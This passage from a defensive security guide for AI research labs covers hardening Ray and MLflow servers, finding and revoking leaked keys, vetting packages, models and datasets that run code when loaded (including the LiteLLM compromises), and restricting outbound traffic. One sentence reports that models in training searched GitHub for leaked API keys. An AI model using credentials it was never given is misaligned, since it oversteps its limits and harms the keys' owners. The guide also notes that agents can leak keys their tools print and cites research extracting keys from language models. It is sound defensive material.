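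This is the false confidence that Anyscale worried about in 2023. The login still protected the rest of the server, so CrowdSec goes too far in calling the effect worse than having no authentication. Still, it is a good reason to test a login on every part of a service before relying on it.

MLflow's developers released a fix in February 2026, and the flaw became public on May 15. CrowdSec first recorded an attack on July 20, then recorded 352 attack signals from 129 addresses over 17 days. It began looking only on June 24, so it would have missed any attacks in the first 40 days after the flaw became public. CrowdSec classifies 79% of the attempts as efforts to take over infrastructure but does not explain how it determined this. The public attack is a single request for a list of jobs, which on its own reveals little about the sender's intent.

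#### A web address that MLflow checked only once

A webhook is a message that a server automatically sends to a web address when something happens, such as the arrival of a new model version. MLflow's function for testing webhooks sends a message and shows the caller the reply. On a default server, it required no login.

MLflow checked only the original address, then looked up the hostname again and followed any redirect, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026). An outsider could therefore supply an address that passed the check but led the server to the cloud's metadata service and its credentials.

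This was at least the second such flaw in the same feature. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier one, fixed in version 3.9.0, in which MLflow did not check the address at all. Version 3.10.0 added a protection that attackers could bypass, and version 3.15.0 fixed the bypass. After several rounds of repair, limiting what the server can reach seems wiser than relying only on its ability to recognize a bad address.

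The security company watchTowr saw attacks on cloud servers within hours of the CVE's assignment, presumably meaning its publication, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. GitHub reserved the CVE number on July 20 and published it on August 17, according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on August 19, and its assessment in the MITRE record lists exploitation as "active" and the attack as automatable. Arghire notes that federal agencies had two weeks to install the fix. An operator who took that long would have stayed exposed until early September, about two weeks after the attacks began.

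| Flaw | Servers affected | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2635, default password | Login on, password unchanged | 3.16.1, or 3.8.0 in older advisories |
| CVE-2026-2652, unprotected job routes | Login on, in some configurations | 3.10.0; GitHub's more cautious advisory gives 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-64849, webhook requests | Default server without a login | 3.15.0 |

Version 3.16.1 or later covers all three on any of these accounts.

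### Hardening a Ray cluster

These steps start with the network and work inwards because a closed port protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. If a cluster is already open to the internet, its operators should block that access and update the cluster the same day, then replace its credentials.

1. Put the cluster on a private network. Make the dashboard listen on the local or a private address, and block all of Ray's ports at the firewall, including 10001. To check, try to connect from outside. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* introduced a tool that lists the ports Ray is using and asks an outside server to connect to them. It can miss a port if the firewall forwards traffic from a different port number. A warning from it shows that something is listening, but not whether it is Ray or whether it requires a login.

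2. If people need the dashboard from elsewhere, add a proxy that requires the organization's usual login. Check that an anonymous visitor gets the login page, then try to reach Ray directly from an ordinary machine on the internal network. The direct connection should fail. A proxy in front of port 8265 achieves little if port 10001 remains open beside it.

3. Turn on Ray's own login explicitly on every machine, whatever the version's default. Ray's documentation suggests submitting a harmless job without a token, which the cluster should refuse. This test needs care in version 2.61, because a client without a token gives up before it contacts the cluster, so the error proves nothing. Turn authentication off in the client first. A protected cluster will then refuse the job, and an open one will run it. The login can still fail if the token crosses the network without encryption, so use an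 SSH tunnel or an encrypted connection.

4. Limit the cluster's rights in the cloud account to the data its jobs read and the results they write. From inside a job, try to list another team's bucket and to change a machine outside the cluster, using test resources. The cloud provider should refuse both. The head machine is the difficult case, because it may need permission to start new workers, and code running there can use the same permission.

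5. Protect the metadata service by requiring a session token, and block access to it for jobs that need no cloud credential. A simple request from inside a job, without the session token, should fail. The session token helps against forged requests like the one Bishop Fox used. It doesn't stop a malicious job, which can run code on the machine and request a session token for itself, so the narrow role in step 4 matters more here.

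6. Keep Ray up to date, with 2.52.0 as the bare minimum. Check the version on each running machine, and in saved container images and old notebook environments, where Saglam warns that outdated copies can remain. No version number can show that a cluster is free of CVE-2023-48022. Before moving to 2.61, distribute the token to every machine. Otherwise the cluster will refuse to start, and a researcher with a deadline may solve this by turning the login off.

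### Hardening an MLflow server

MLflow needs the same layers, but the checks are different because many programs have a legitimate reason to contact the server.

1. Allow connections only from the networks where people and training jobs use it. Test from outside the organization, and also from an agent's sandbox or another part of the cluster that has no need for MLflow. Both attempts should fail. Opening the server to the whole internal network is the usual weakness, since one malicious package anywhere inside can then reach it.

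2. Put an authenticating proxy in front of the entire server, so that it also covers functions that a future version adds. Without logging in, request an ordinary page, the job list, the webhook functions and the trace function. The proxy should refuse every request before it reaches MLflow. Operators can undo this protection by exempting the addresses that scripts use, because scripts can't fill in a login page. Giving each script its own credential avoids the exemption.

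3. Turn on MLflow's login and replace the default administrator password before connecting the server to the network. Try the old password, which should fail, and repeat the anonymous requests from step 2 from a machine that can bypass the proxy. Test after an upgrade too, because a new version may not change a password that the server has already saved in its database. Turn off job execution if nobody uses it.

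4. Limit the server's account to its own bucket and database. From that account, try to read a different bucket and confirm that the provider refuses. Even a narrow account can read every model stored on that server, so an especially sensitive project should have a separate server and bucket.

5. Require a session token for the metadata service, and check that a simple request from the MLflow machine fails. This would probably have blocked the plainest use of the webhook flaw, in which the attacker chose the address but not the rest of the request. The server may need the metadata service for its own storage credential, so blocking the address completely could stop it working. Default-deny egress can at least keep webhooks from reaching other internal services.

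6. Install 3.16.1 or later, restart the server, and ask the running program for its version. An updated package on disk doesn't replace the old program in memory. Then repeat the password and anonymous-request tests, since a version number can't reveal a default password or an exemption in the proxy.

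## Finding, revoking and replacing leaked keys

Researchers often publish their keys by accident, so an attacker who wants a laboratory's keys may not need a flaw like the ones in MLflow. A leaked key works for anyone who finds it until its owner revokes it, even if the file that contained it has been deleted. Revoking a key means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it.

### Where research keys leak

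Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a scan of thousands of public code repositories in which notebooks leaked more working keys than any other type of file. Some researchers had typed a key directly into a cell, while others leaked one despite taking more care. For example, one developer loaded an Azure OpenAI key from the environment, as good practice recommends, but then printed the settings to check them, and the notebook saved the key in its output.

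When a researcher commits a notebook that contains a key, Git saves the key in a snapshot of the project. A later commit can remove the key from the current version, but the earlier snapshot still contains it, and anyone who copies the repository normally gets its full history.

Deleting a fork, which is a copy of a repository under another account, doesn't remove a leaked key. GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so anyone who has the identifier of a commit from a deleted fork can still read that commit through the original repository. Leon explains in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that a program can guess shortened identifiers or look them up in a public archive of GitHub activity. Leon checked three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working keys in deleted forks. People had apparently forked the code, pasted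 a key into an example file, and deleted the fork when they finished.

The same design can expose the private commits of a laboratory that releases code with a paper. If the laboratory has a private fork for internal work and then makes the original repository public, outsiders can read whatever it committed to the fork before the release.

Programs also print keys into their logs. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face and two similar sites. They flagged 936 Hugging Face apps that stored keys in the recommended way but seemed to print them in logs that outsiders could read. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed only 94. At that rate, probably about 176 of the 936 were real leaks.

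Container images, the packaged files from which containers start, can also contain keys. An image consists of layers, and a file deleted in a later layer remains in the earlier one. Gu and colleagues found 357 different tokens in the images of Hugging Face apps and 393 in images on Replicate, another hosting site.

Public datasets contain even more leaked keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Many datasets consist of text or code collected from elsewhere, so a key can end up in one even if its owner has never used Hugging Face. A model trained on the data can also reproduce the key. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes getting three language models to output keys that also appeared in public GitHub files, although the researchers did not test whether the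 keys still worked.

A laboratory that scans only its own repositories will miss many of these leaks. Wiz found that 56% of the keys that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28% of the internal leaks it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while rushing to fix something.

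### Wiz's study of leading AI companies

In November 2025, Wiz published *Exposure Report*, a study of the prominent private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Wiz searched more deeply than a normal scan does, covering full commit histories, deleted forks, automated build logs, and gists (short files shared on GitHub). It also identified the companies' employees and contributors and searched their public repositories. It looked for newer types of key that common scanners miss, including those for the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

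Wiz verified at least one leaked key at 65% of the companies it analysed. It analysed slightly fewer than 50, because it excluded "the few without a GitHub presence", but it did not say how many it excluded. If it excluded between one and seven, 65% would mean 28 to 32 companies.

Wiz sells a secret scanner, so it benefits from alarming results. But it counted only keys it had verified, so false alarms probably didn't inflate the figure. A bigger limitation is that a company with one minor leak counts the same as one with hundreds. The figure also doesn't show that AI companies are worse than others. Wiz's earlier, less systematic search found keys at about 20% of the organizations it checked, but one would expect a deeper search to find more.

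At one company, which Wiz did not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company's employees had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models.

Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies either failed to reach them or got no reply. Wiz doesn't separate the two or say how many companies were involved. A laboratory can easily avoid being unreachable by publishing a security contact address and making sure somebody reads the messages sent to it.

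Wiz's method also works well for a laboratory checking itself, if it adds container images, job logs, chat tools and datasets to the places searched. The laboratory should not ignore a key just because the scanner can't confirm that it works. For example, an intruder on the network can use an internal database password that a scanner outside the network can't test.

### How long leaked keys work and how soon attackers try them

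GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in public GitHub commits from 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It added many detectors for AI services in 2025, so part of the increase may reflect better detection. The total includes keys that no longer work.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counts only working credentials. The company, another scanner vendor, took a copy of 224 million public repositories made by August 2025 and tested the credentials in July 2026. The median working credential had been public for 784 days. A typical leaked key may not last that long, because the count excludes keys that their owners had already revoked.

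GitGuardian provides a better measure of how slowly owners respond, because it retests the same keys in later years. Of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. Some may belong to abandoned test accounts with nothing worth stealing, but it is unlikely that most do.

Attackers are much faster. In May 2026, the security research blog CyberDesserts put decoy Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on a server that looked like AI infrastructure. Its *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that in six cases, someone used a key 30 to 105 seconds after an attacker first read it. In a seventh, it took 37 minutes. The sample is small, and these times exclude how long attackers took to find the server. Often one machine collected a key and another tested it, and attempts to use the keys continued for at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down.

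The time to first use also depends on where the key leaks. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* summarizes an older test by Cybenari, in which the fastest use of a decoy key took 127 seconds on GitHub and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, a public site for container images. Not everyone who tries a key is a thief. When the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, people tested them within minutes, but nearly all the attempts came from one company. The finder may also be an AI agent. OpenAI has disclosed that models in training searched GitHub for leaked keys (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

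Automatic revocation can match this speed. GitHub (2021) announced that it would scan public commits for OpenAI keys and forward any it found to OpenAI, which would disable them within seconds. But Wiz notes that most services in such arrangements don't revoke keys automatically, because that could interrupt their customers' work. A laboratory therefore needs to be able to revoke a key itself, at any hour.

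### What to do when a key leaks

1. Revoke the key. Write down its identifier and permissions first, which takes a minute and makes the later steps easier. Teams often delay because they fear breaking something, but a training run can usually restart from its last checkpoint. Then test that the key has stopped working, and keep testing for a while. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten Google keys and found that they went on working for a median of about 16 minutes, and in one case nearly 23. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes and watching for use during that time. Google's service account keys stopped after about five seconds.

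2. Read the access logs, starting from the day the key became public and not the day somebody noticed. Look for unfamiliar addresses and for services that the workload never uses. One attacker in CyberDesserts' test tried AWS's identity, storage, email and notification services in turn within about six minutes. AWS's audit log typically arrives 5 to 15 minutes late, so check it again later. Also look for new credentials. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a way to detect intruders who use leaked keys for Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service, to create further access keys. Those would survive the revocation of the first.

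3. Work out everything the key could reach, even if the logs show no misuse, because they may not record every read or go back far enough. If the key could read other credentials, revoke those too. If it could write to storage, compare the models and data there with copies that the thief could not have changed.

4. Replace the key with one that has fewer permissions, and update every program that used the old one. There may be more copies than anyone remembers. GitGuardian analysed data that malicious software had stolen from 6,943 machines and found each working key in about eight places on the same machine.

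5. Remove the public copy. For a key in Git, this means rewriting the repository's history, asking GitHub to clear its cached pages, and asking everyone with a fork or a local copy to replace it. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* points out that this may not be worth the trouble once the key is dead. It is still worth doing if the same file contains patient records or other data that nobody can revoke.

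Starting with step 5 is a mistake because the key keeps working during the slowest part of the process. A colleague with an old copy can also put the key back by pulling and pushing as usual. GitHub warns that people with old copies may notice that the history has changed, compare the two versions and find the key. Leon describes a technology company that deleted a repository as soon as it learned that the repository contained a private key to an employee's GitHub account, but Leon could still read the key through a fork. Rewriting the history can also destroy the record of when the key first appeared, which the laboratory needs for step 2.

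### Preventing the next leak

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning before commit | Publishing a key that the scanner recognizes | Leaks in logs, images and chats, or of unfamiliar types of key | Free tools; some false alarms, and every user has to install the check |
| Secrets manager, a service that stores keys and gives them to approved programs | Permanent copies in code and settings files | A program or person printing the key after fetching it | Days or weeks to set up; jobs may fail if the service is down |
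| Keys limited to one project | A leak in one project exposing the others | Theft or damage within that project | More keys to create and track |
| Spending cap | A huge bill from stolen computing power or AI services | Theft of models and data | A thief or a busy week can use up the budget and stop legitimate work |
| Short-lived credentials issued to a workload's identity | Use of an old leaked credential | Theft and immediate use while the workload is running | The most setup; some outside services accept only permanent keys |

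The easiest first step is to scan for keys before each commit. GitHub can also scan commits when a user uploads them and block any that contain a key it recognizes. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognized types of credential reach public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials it found were of types GitHub doesn't recognize. Notebook users should also clear saved output automatically before each commit, which removes printed keys of every type.

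A secrets manager makes replacement much easier, because an administrator can change the key in one place. It would not have helped the developer who loaded the Azure key properly and then printed it. An agent is especially likely to repeat this mistake, since whatever its tools print becomes text that it may copy into a message or a file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors don't cover this route. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping the key outside the agent. A separate program holds the key, makes the request and returns only the result.

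Some cloud budgets only send a warning email when spending reaches the limit, so the laboratory should check that the provider refuses further requests.

Short-lived credentials can replace permanent keys. For example, a Kubernetes training job that needs to read a storage bucket sends its service account token to the cloud provider. The provider checks that the cluster signed the token, looks up what the account may do, and returns a credential that lasts, say, an hour. The job requests another before that one expires. The researcher never handles a key, so they have none to paste into a notebook or chat.

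A malicious package inside the job can make the same request, and an hour is long enough for a fast attacker, so these credentials also need narrow permissions.

### Comparing two leaked tokens

In this invented example, a laboratory stores 2 TB of models in one place and adds a new model every day. A token leaks, and a thief who can copy data at 100 MB a second finds it immediately. The laboratory discovers the leak 90 days later.

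If the token never expires, the thief has 90 days, or 2,160 hours, to use it. At 100 MB per second, copying all 2 TB takes less than six hours, and the thief can return to copy each new model. If the token lasts one hour, the thief can copy at most 360 GB, or 18% of the store.

| Token | Longest time a thief can use it | Most data a thief can copy | Can a thief replace models? |
|---|---|---|---|
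| Write access, never expires | 2,160 hours | All 2 TB and every new model | Yes, at any time in the 90 days |
| Read-only, never expires | 2,160 hours | All 2 TB and every new model | No |
| Write access, one hour | 1 hour | 360 GB | Yes, during that hour |
| Read-only, one hour | 1 hour | 360 GB | No |

If the first token leaks, the laboratory has to check every stored model, including the 90 it added after the leak, because the thief could have replaced any of them. If its logs go back only 30 days, it can't find out what happened in the first 60 days after the leak. If the last token leaks, the laboratory has to read one hour of logs and doesn't have to check any models for tampering.

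Limiting the token to read access stops a thief from changing the models but not from copying them. The one-hour limit reduces copying, but a thief with write access could still do serious damage in that hour. The 360 GB that a thief could copy in that time could include the one model they want, so the laboratory should also limit the token to the folder that the job needs.

The one-hour token is even safer if it leaks through a notebook or a container image, because it will have expired by the time the researcher publishes the file the next day.

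### Why many workloads shouldn't share one credential

Suppose 40 workloads use the same token, and its log shows that someone downloaded models at three in the morning. The log identifies the token but not the workload, so the request could have come from any of the 40 or from an outsider. Network addresses may not help, because workloads in one cluster often reach the internet through the same address. This loss of attribution means the laboratory can't tell which workload leaked the token or which requests were legitimate.

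A shared token is also harder to revoke, because revoking it stops all 40 workloads. Somebody has to find their owners, give each one a new token and restart the jobs, so staff are strongly tempted to delay revocation until the current runs finish. If the laboratory then issues another shared token without finding the source of the leak, the same workload may leak that one too.

A shared token also needs every permission that any of the 40 workloads needs, so if only one of them has to upload models, the other 39 can upload them too.

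Copying makes a leaked key harder to trace. Gu and colleagues found that an official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account. Developers had built other apps from the same files, and the token had spread to the container images of 76 of them. The team could revoke the token, but could not have told from a request made with it which of the 77 images it came from. OpenAI's research workloads had a similar weakness because they shared a credential for their package server.

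The alternative to sharing a credential is to give each workload its own, with its own name in the logs. Issuing credentials by hand for thousands of short jobs would be impractical, but a cluster that issues them to workload identities can do it automatically if each project or job has a separate identity. If a laboratory runs every job under one default service account, the credentials will be short-lived but still shared.

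## Handling packages, models and datasets that run code when loaded

Giving each job its own narrow credential limits the damage from a leak, but all the code in the job can still use that credential. Strangers wrote nearly all of that code, which comes in packages, models and datasets, and some of it runs as soon as somebody installs or opens them.

### Why loading can run code

A Python package can run code during installation. If pip, Python's standard installer, downloads a package as source code, it runs the package's build script. Most popular packages also come prebuilt, and pip unpacks those without running their code. But a prebuilt package can add a ".pth" file to Python's package folder, and Python executes certain lines in such files every time it starts, even for programs that never use the package.

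Model weights are numbers, but people often save them in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can call functions, including one that runs system commands, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's command. Since version 2.6, the training library PyTorch has by default rejected files that call functions outside an approved list, but users can turn this protection off.

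Some models also need their own Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a settings file can describe a model built from standard layers, but not one with a new kind of internal mechanism. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs a model's custom code if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. That code can do anything the user can do on the machine.

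Datasets can also run code when loaded. Older versions of Hugging Face's Datasets library could run a loading script supplied with the data. Version 4.0 removed this feature in 2025, but old environments may still have it. A dataset saved as a pickle file is as dangerous as a pickled model. One of the 2026 attacks on Hugging Face used a malicious dataset.

### Whose credentials the code gets

The code runs with the access of the person or workload that loaded it, so it can use the keys saved on a laptop or the credentials issued to a cluster job. A build server may also hold the keys for publishing the laboratory's own software. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes attackers using such keys to infect more packages, which then steal more keys.

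Using short-lived credentials doesn't prevent malicious packages from stealing them. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package within about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The malware searched for stored keys and also requested fresh tokens from GitHub and Azure, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026).

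### Custom code on five model-sharing platforms

Siddiq and colleagues searched five platforms for models with custom loading code. Their counts add up to 46,097 repositories, which they describe as around 45,000. They included any repository with a certain tag or typical file names, so some of these models may load without the custom code. The total probably also includes duplicates, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024. The table shows the platforms' safeguards as of October 2025.

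| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 (1.7% of all) | Automatic scans for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked keys | Banners and file badges |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 (3.2%) | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 (4.6%) | None documented | Only after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 (all) | None documented | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |
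| OpenMMLab | 16 (all) | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented |

None of the platforms fully isolates custom code when a model loads. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organization's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its code.

Siddiq and colleagues then ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, three programs that look for weaknesses in code, on the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. On Hugging Face, each program flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. Most of the individual warnings are less alarming than they sound. About 78% of Bandit's warnings were about "assert" statements, which programmers ordinarily use to check that a value is what they expect.

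More than 98% of CodeQL's warnings were about comparing secrets in a way that could reveal them through differences in timing. Many are probably false alarms, because rules like this match variable names such as "token", and in language-model code a token is usually a piece of text. Bandit's warnings about hard-coded passwords may be wrong for the same reason.

Semgrep's results are more useful. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe formats such as pickle, and about a fifth involved running text as code. Semgrep flagged 1,691 of 36,697 Hugging Face repositories for any reason, so Siddiq and colleagues' description of these problems as widespread seems too strong there. The description fits PyTorch Hub better, where Semgrep flagged 10 of 26 repositories.

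These programs mostly detect careless coding. A malicious author can write tidy code that sends a user's keys to a website, and the programs may not flag it. Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware signatures, but 83% of the matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D-drawing file format. They found no clear evidence of embedded malware.

They also read 612 developer discussions about the trust options, 519 of them issues and proposed changes on GitHub. Many users thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata, and did not realize that it ran code. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model, or didn't know which files would run. Some could not work out where to set the option to get a model to load.

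People who post about an option have usually had trouble with it, so the discussions can't show how common these misunderstandings are among all users. But they are a good reason not to rely on each researcher's consent as the main protection.

### How LiteLLM came to publish a credential stealer

Malicious releases of LiteLLM, the gateway that holds keys for commercial AI services, were published twice in 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October release to a leaked key that nobody revoked.

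On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but the master key stayed active. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories. The platform only needed to propose code changes, so a token with much narrower permissions would have been enough.

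The attacker used the owner's token to steal two engineers' tokens and to redirect the release system to a malicious repository. Normally, an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish quickly, and the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the normal approval rule anyway.

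Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. PyPI froze it by 13:23, so it was available there for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. The infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), the security company's first report on the attack, found that the malware stole cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, gives a fuller list from SafeDep, another security company. The list includes SSH keys, Kubernetes credentials, browser passwords and the provider keys in LiteLLM's own database. On cloud machines, the malware also requested credentials from the metadata service. A ".pth" file ran the malware whenever Python started.

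Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Automated jobs can download a package many times, so the number of victims is probably much smaller. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. A laboratory that read about the attack the next morning would have revoked its keys too late to stop the attacker from trying them.

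Checking the publisher would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the release. In the March attack, the attackers had instead stolen a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process, and uploaded two malicious versions directly. LiteLLM then adopted PyPI's recommended system of short-lived publishing tokens, which makes a stolen token less useful but can't stop someone who controls the official pipeline.

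Accounts of the March attack give different durations and download counts. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it received the uploads and quarantined them. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations.

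PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack fetched the latest version automatically. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions, so a researcher could have installed a malicious version without choosing to install LiteLLM.

Similar attacks have hit other research tools. Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), lists two versions of its popular training library that apparently harvested credentials. The company tells users to replace every exposed credential and rebuild affected machines, which is also the right response to the LiteLLM malware.

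### A procedure for outside packages, models and datasets

1. Pin the exact version and hash of everything the laboratory loads. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so the installer can reject a file that somebody has changed. The Python tools uv and pip-compile can write lock files with hashes, whereas `pip freeze` records only versions. For models and datasets, pin the full commit identifier, because the owner can change what a branch contains. If a model's custom code comes from a second repository, pin that too. Container images need a fixed digest (the image's hash), since in October LiteLLM's "latest" and "main-stable" tags pointed to infected images. To test the setup, change one recorded hash and check that installation fails.

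2. Delay new releases. PyPI uses three days as its example, and uv has a setting that ignores anything newer. The delay must also apply when somebody updates a lock file. Otherwise the tool can record a malicious version and its hash, and every later installation will faithfully reproduce it.

3. Prefer weights in the safetensors format, which contains the numbers and a description of their layout but no instructions to run. This doesn't make the whole repository safe, because custom Python code can sit beside the weights. Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually means opening it first, so do that in a sandbox.

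4. Open unfamiliar packages, models and datasets in a sandbox without credentials. It should have no saved keys, shared folders or access to the metadata service, and no route to the internet once the download is complete. Put a fake key outside the sandbox and check that code inside can't read it. Delete the sandbox afterwards.

5. Copy approved files into an internal store, and let ordinary jobs load only from there. Record each file's source and hash, who approved it, and when. Then try to load something that nobody has approved, which should fail. A package mirror, an internal server that fetches and caches public packages, doesn't do this job if it fetches whatever a user requests, and it can also become a route out of the environment.

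A shared lock file, a three-day delay and a folder of approved models may be enough for a small group to start with. Agents need the same limits as researchers, because they can install packages much faster than anyone can review them.

### What scanning misses

Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses for uploaded models, including PickleScan and ModelScan. The scanners reported nothing in the custom code that runs during loading. Most of them look for malicious instructions inside model files and don't analyse the Python code beside them, so a clean result is little evidence that the code is safe.

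A scanner can also miss malware that a script downloads when it runs. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model, discovered on May 7, 2026. Its instructions told users to run a script, which displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change that command without changing the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords and session cookies, SSH files and cryptocurrency wallets.

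The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the download count almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

Running the program in a sandbox might not have exposed it as malware either, because the program checked for virtual machines, small disks and low memory. But the sandbox would still have kept the researcher's real passwords out of reach. Isolation is therefore more dependable than scanning, although scanning is easy and catches known malware.

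### What a delay costs

The October LiteLLM release was on PyPI for 103 minutes. A job that installed the latest version once that day, at a random time, had a 7% chance of getting it. A laboratory with 20 such jobs, starting at independent times, had a 77% chance that at least one did. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected every job from both the March and the October releases.

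Reviews delay researchers who need something new, such as a library released the same day as the model that requires it. If a laboratory gets four such requests a week and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take about 100 hours a year, plus the time researchers spend waiting. A laboratory that can't spare the time for reviews could let people use new releases only in sandboxes without credentials.

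Delaying security fixes is more dangerous. The first recorded attack on marimo came less than 10 hours after the advisory, so a three-day wait would have left a server exposed for another 62 hours. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default. Laboratories that update by hand need a similar exception.

A delay also helps only if somebody else finds the malware first. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, and some of those would presumably have come later if everybody had waited three days. But security companies can inspect new releases without waiting for victims, and Socket published its October report about two hours after the malicious upload.

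For models, three days may be too short. HiddenLayer's May report lists six more repositories with a nearly identical malicious script, all uploaded on April 24, almost two weeks earlier. Researchers can try a new model in the sandbox on its first day, and the laboratory can decide later whether to approve it for jobs with access to real data.

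## Restricting outbound network access

Outside such sandboxes, research machines can usually connect to any address on the internet, partly because their jobs rely on many external services. The fine-tuning job on interview transcripts, for example, installs packages from PyPI, downloads a model from Hugging Face, sends its error rates to a hosted experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases, and calls a commercial model's API to grade the results. Each service may use several hostnames and change them without warning. Cloud firewalls also normally block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones, so outbound access stays open unless the group restricts it.

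An intruder whose code runs on a machine with unrestricted outbound access can fetch tools, receive commands and send data out. The infected Ray clusters fetched new instructions from GitLab every 15 minutes, and the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face got its malicious command from a text-sharing site. Blocking those connections would have greatly limited what the first program could do, though it would still have started.

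Egress rules don't help much on a server that is open to the internet. Firewalls normally let out replies to incoming requests, so an intruder can collect stolen keys in those replies, as in Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot.

### Five levels of restriction

| Level | What still works | What breaks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything | Nothing | Everything |
| Logged | Everything | Nothing | Everything, but it leaves a record |
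| Filtered by domain | Packages, models and APIs on approved sites | Anything new or unlisted | Connections under a false name, misuse of approved sites, data hidden in name lookups |
| Default-deny with a proxy | Approved web requests | Programs that ignore proxy settings, and many that don't use web protocols | Misuse of approved sites, attacks on the proxy, routes through other internal services |
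| No route | Work on files already inside | Live installs, hosted trackers, outside APIs | Whatever people carry in and out, and any connection they overlooked |

Logging outbound connections doesn't block them, but it is the easiest useful step. A record of each connection's time, source, destination and size can reveal a machine that contacts the same unfamiliar address every 15 minutes. It also shows which connections the group would need to allow at the next level.

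A firewall that filters by domain gets the destination's name from the DNS lookup or from the unencrypted start of the connection. It can block known bad sites or permit only sites on an approved list (an allowlist). An allowlist is much stronger, because an attacker can get around a list of bad sites by registering a new domain. But a program can still get past an allowlist by presenting an approved name while connecting to the attacker's own server, unless the firewall checks that the name and address match.

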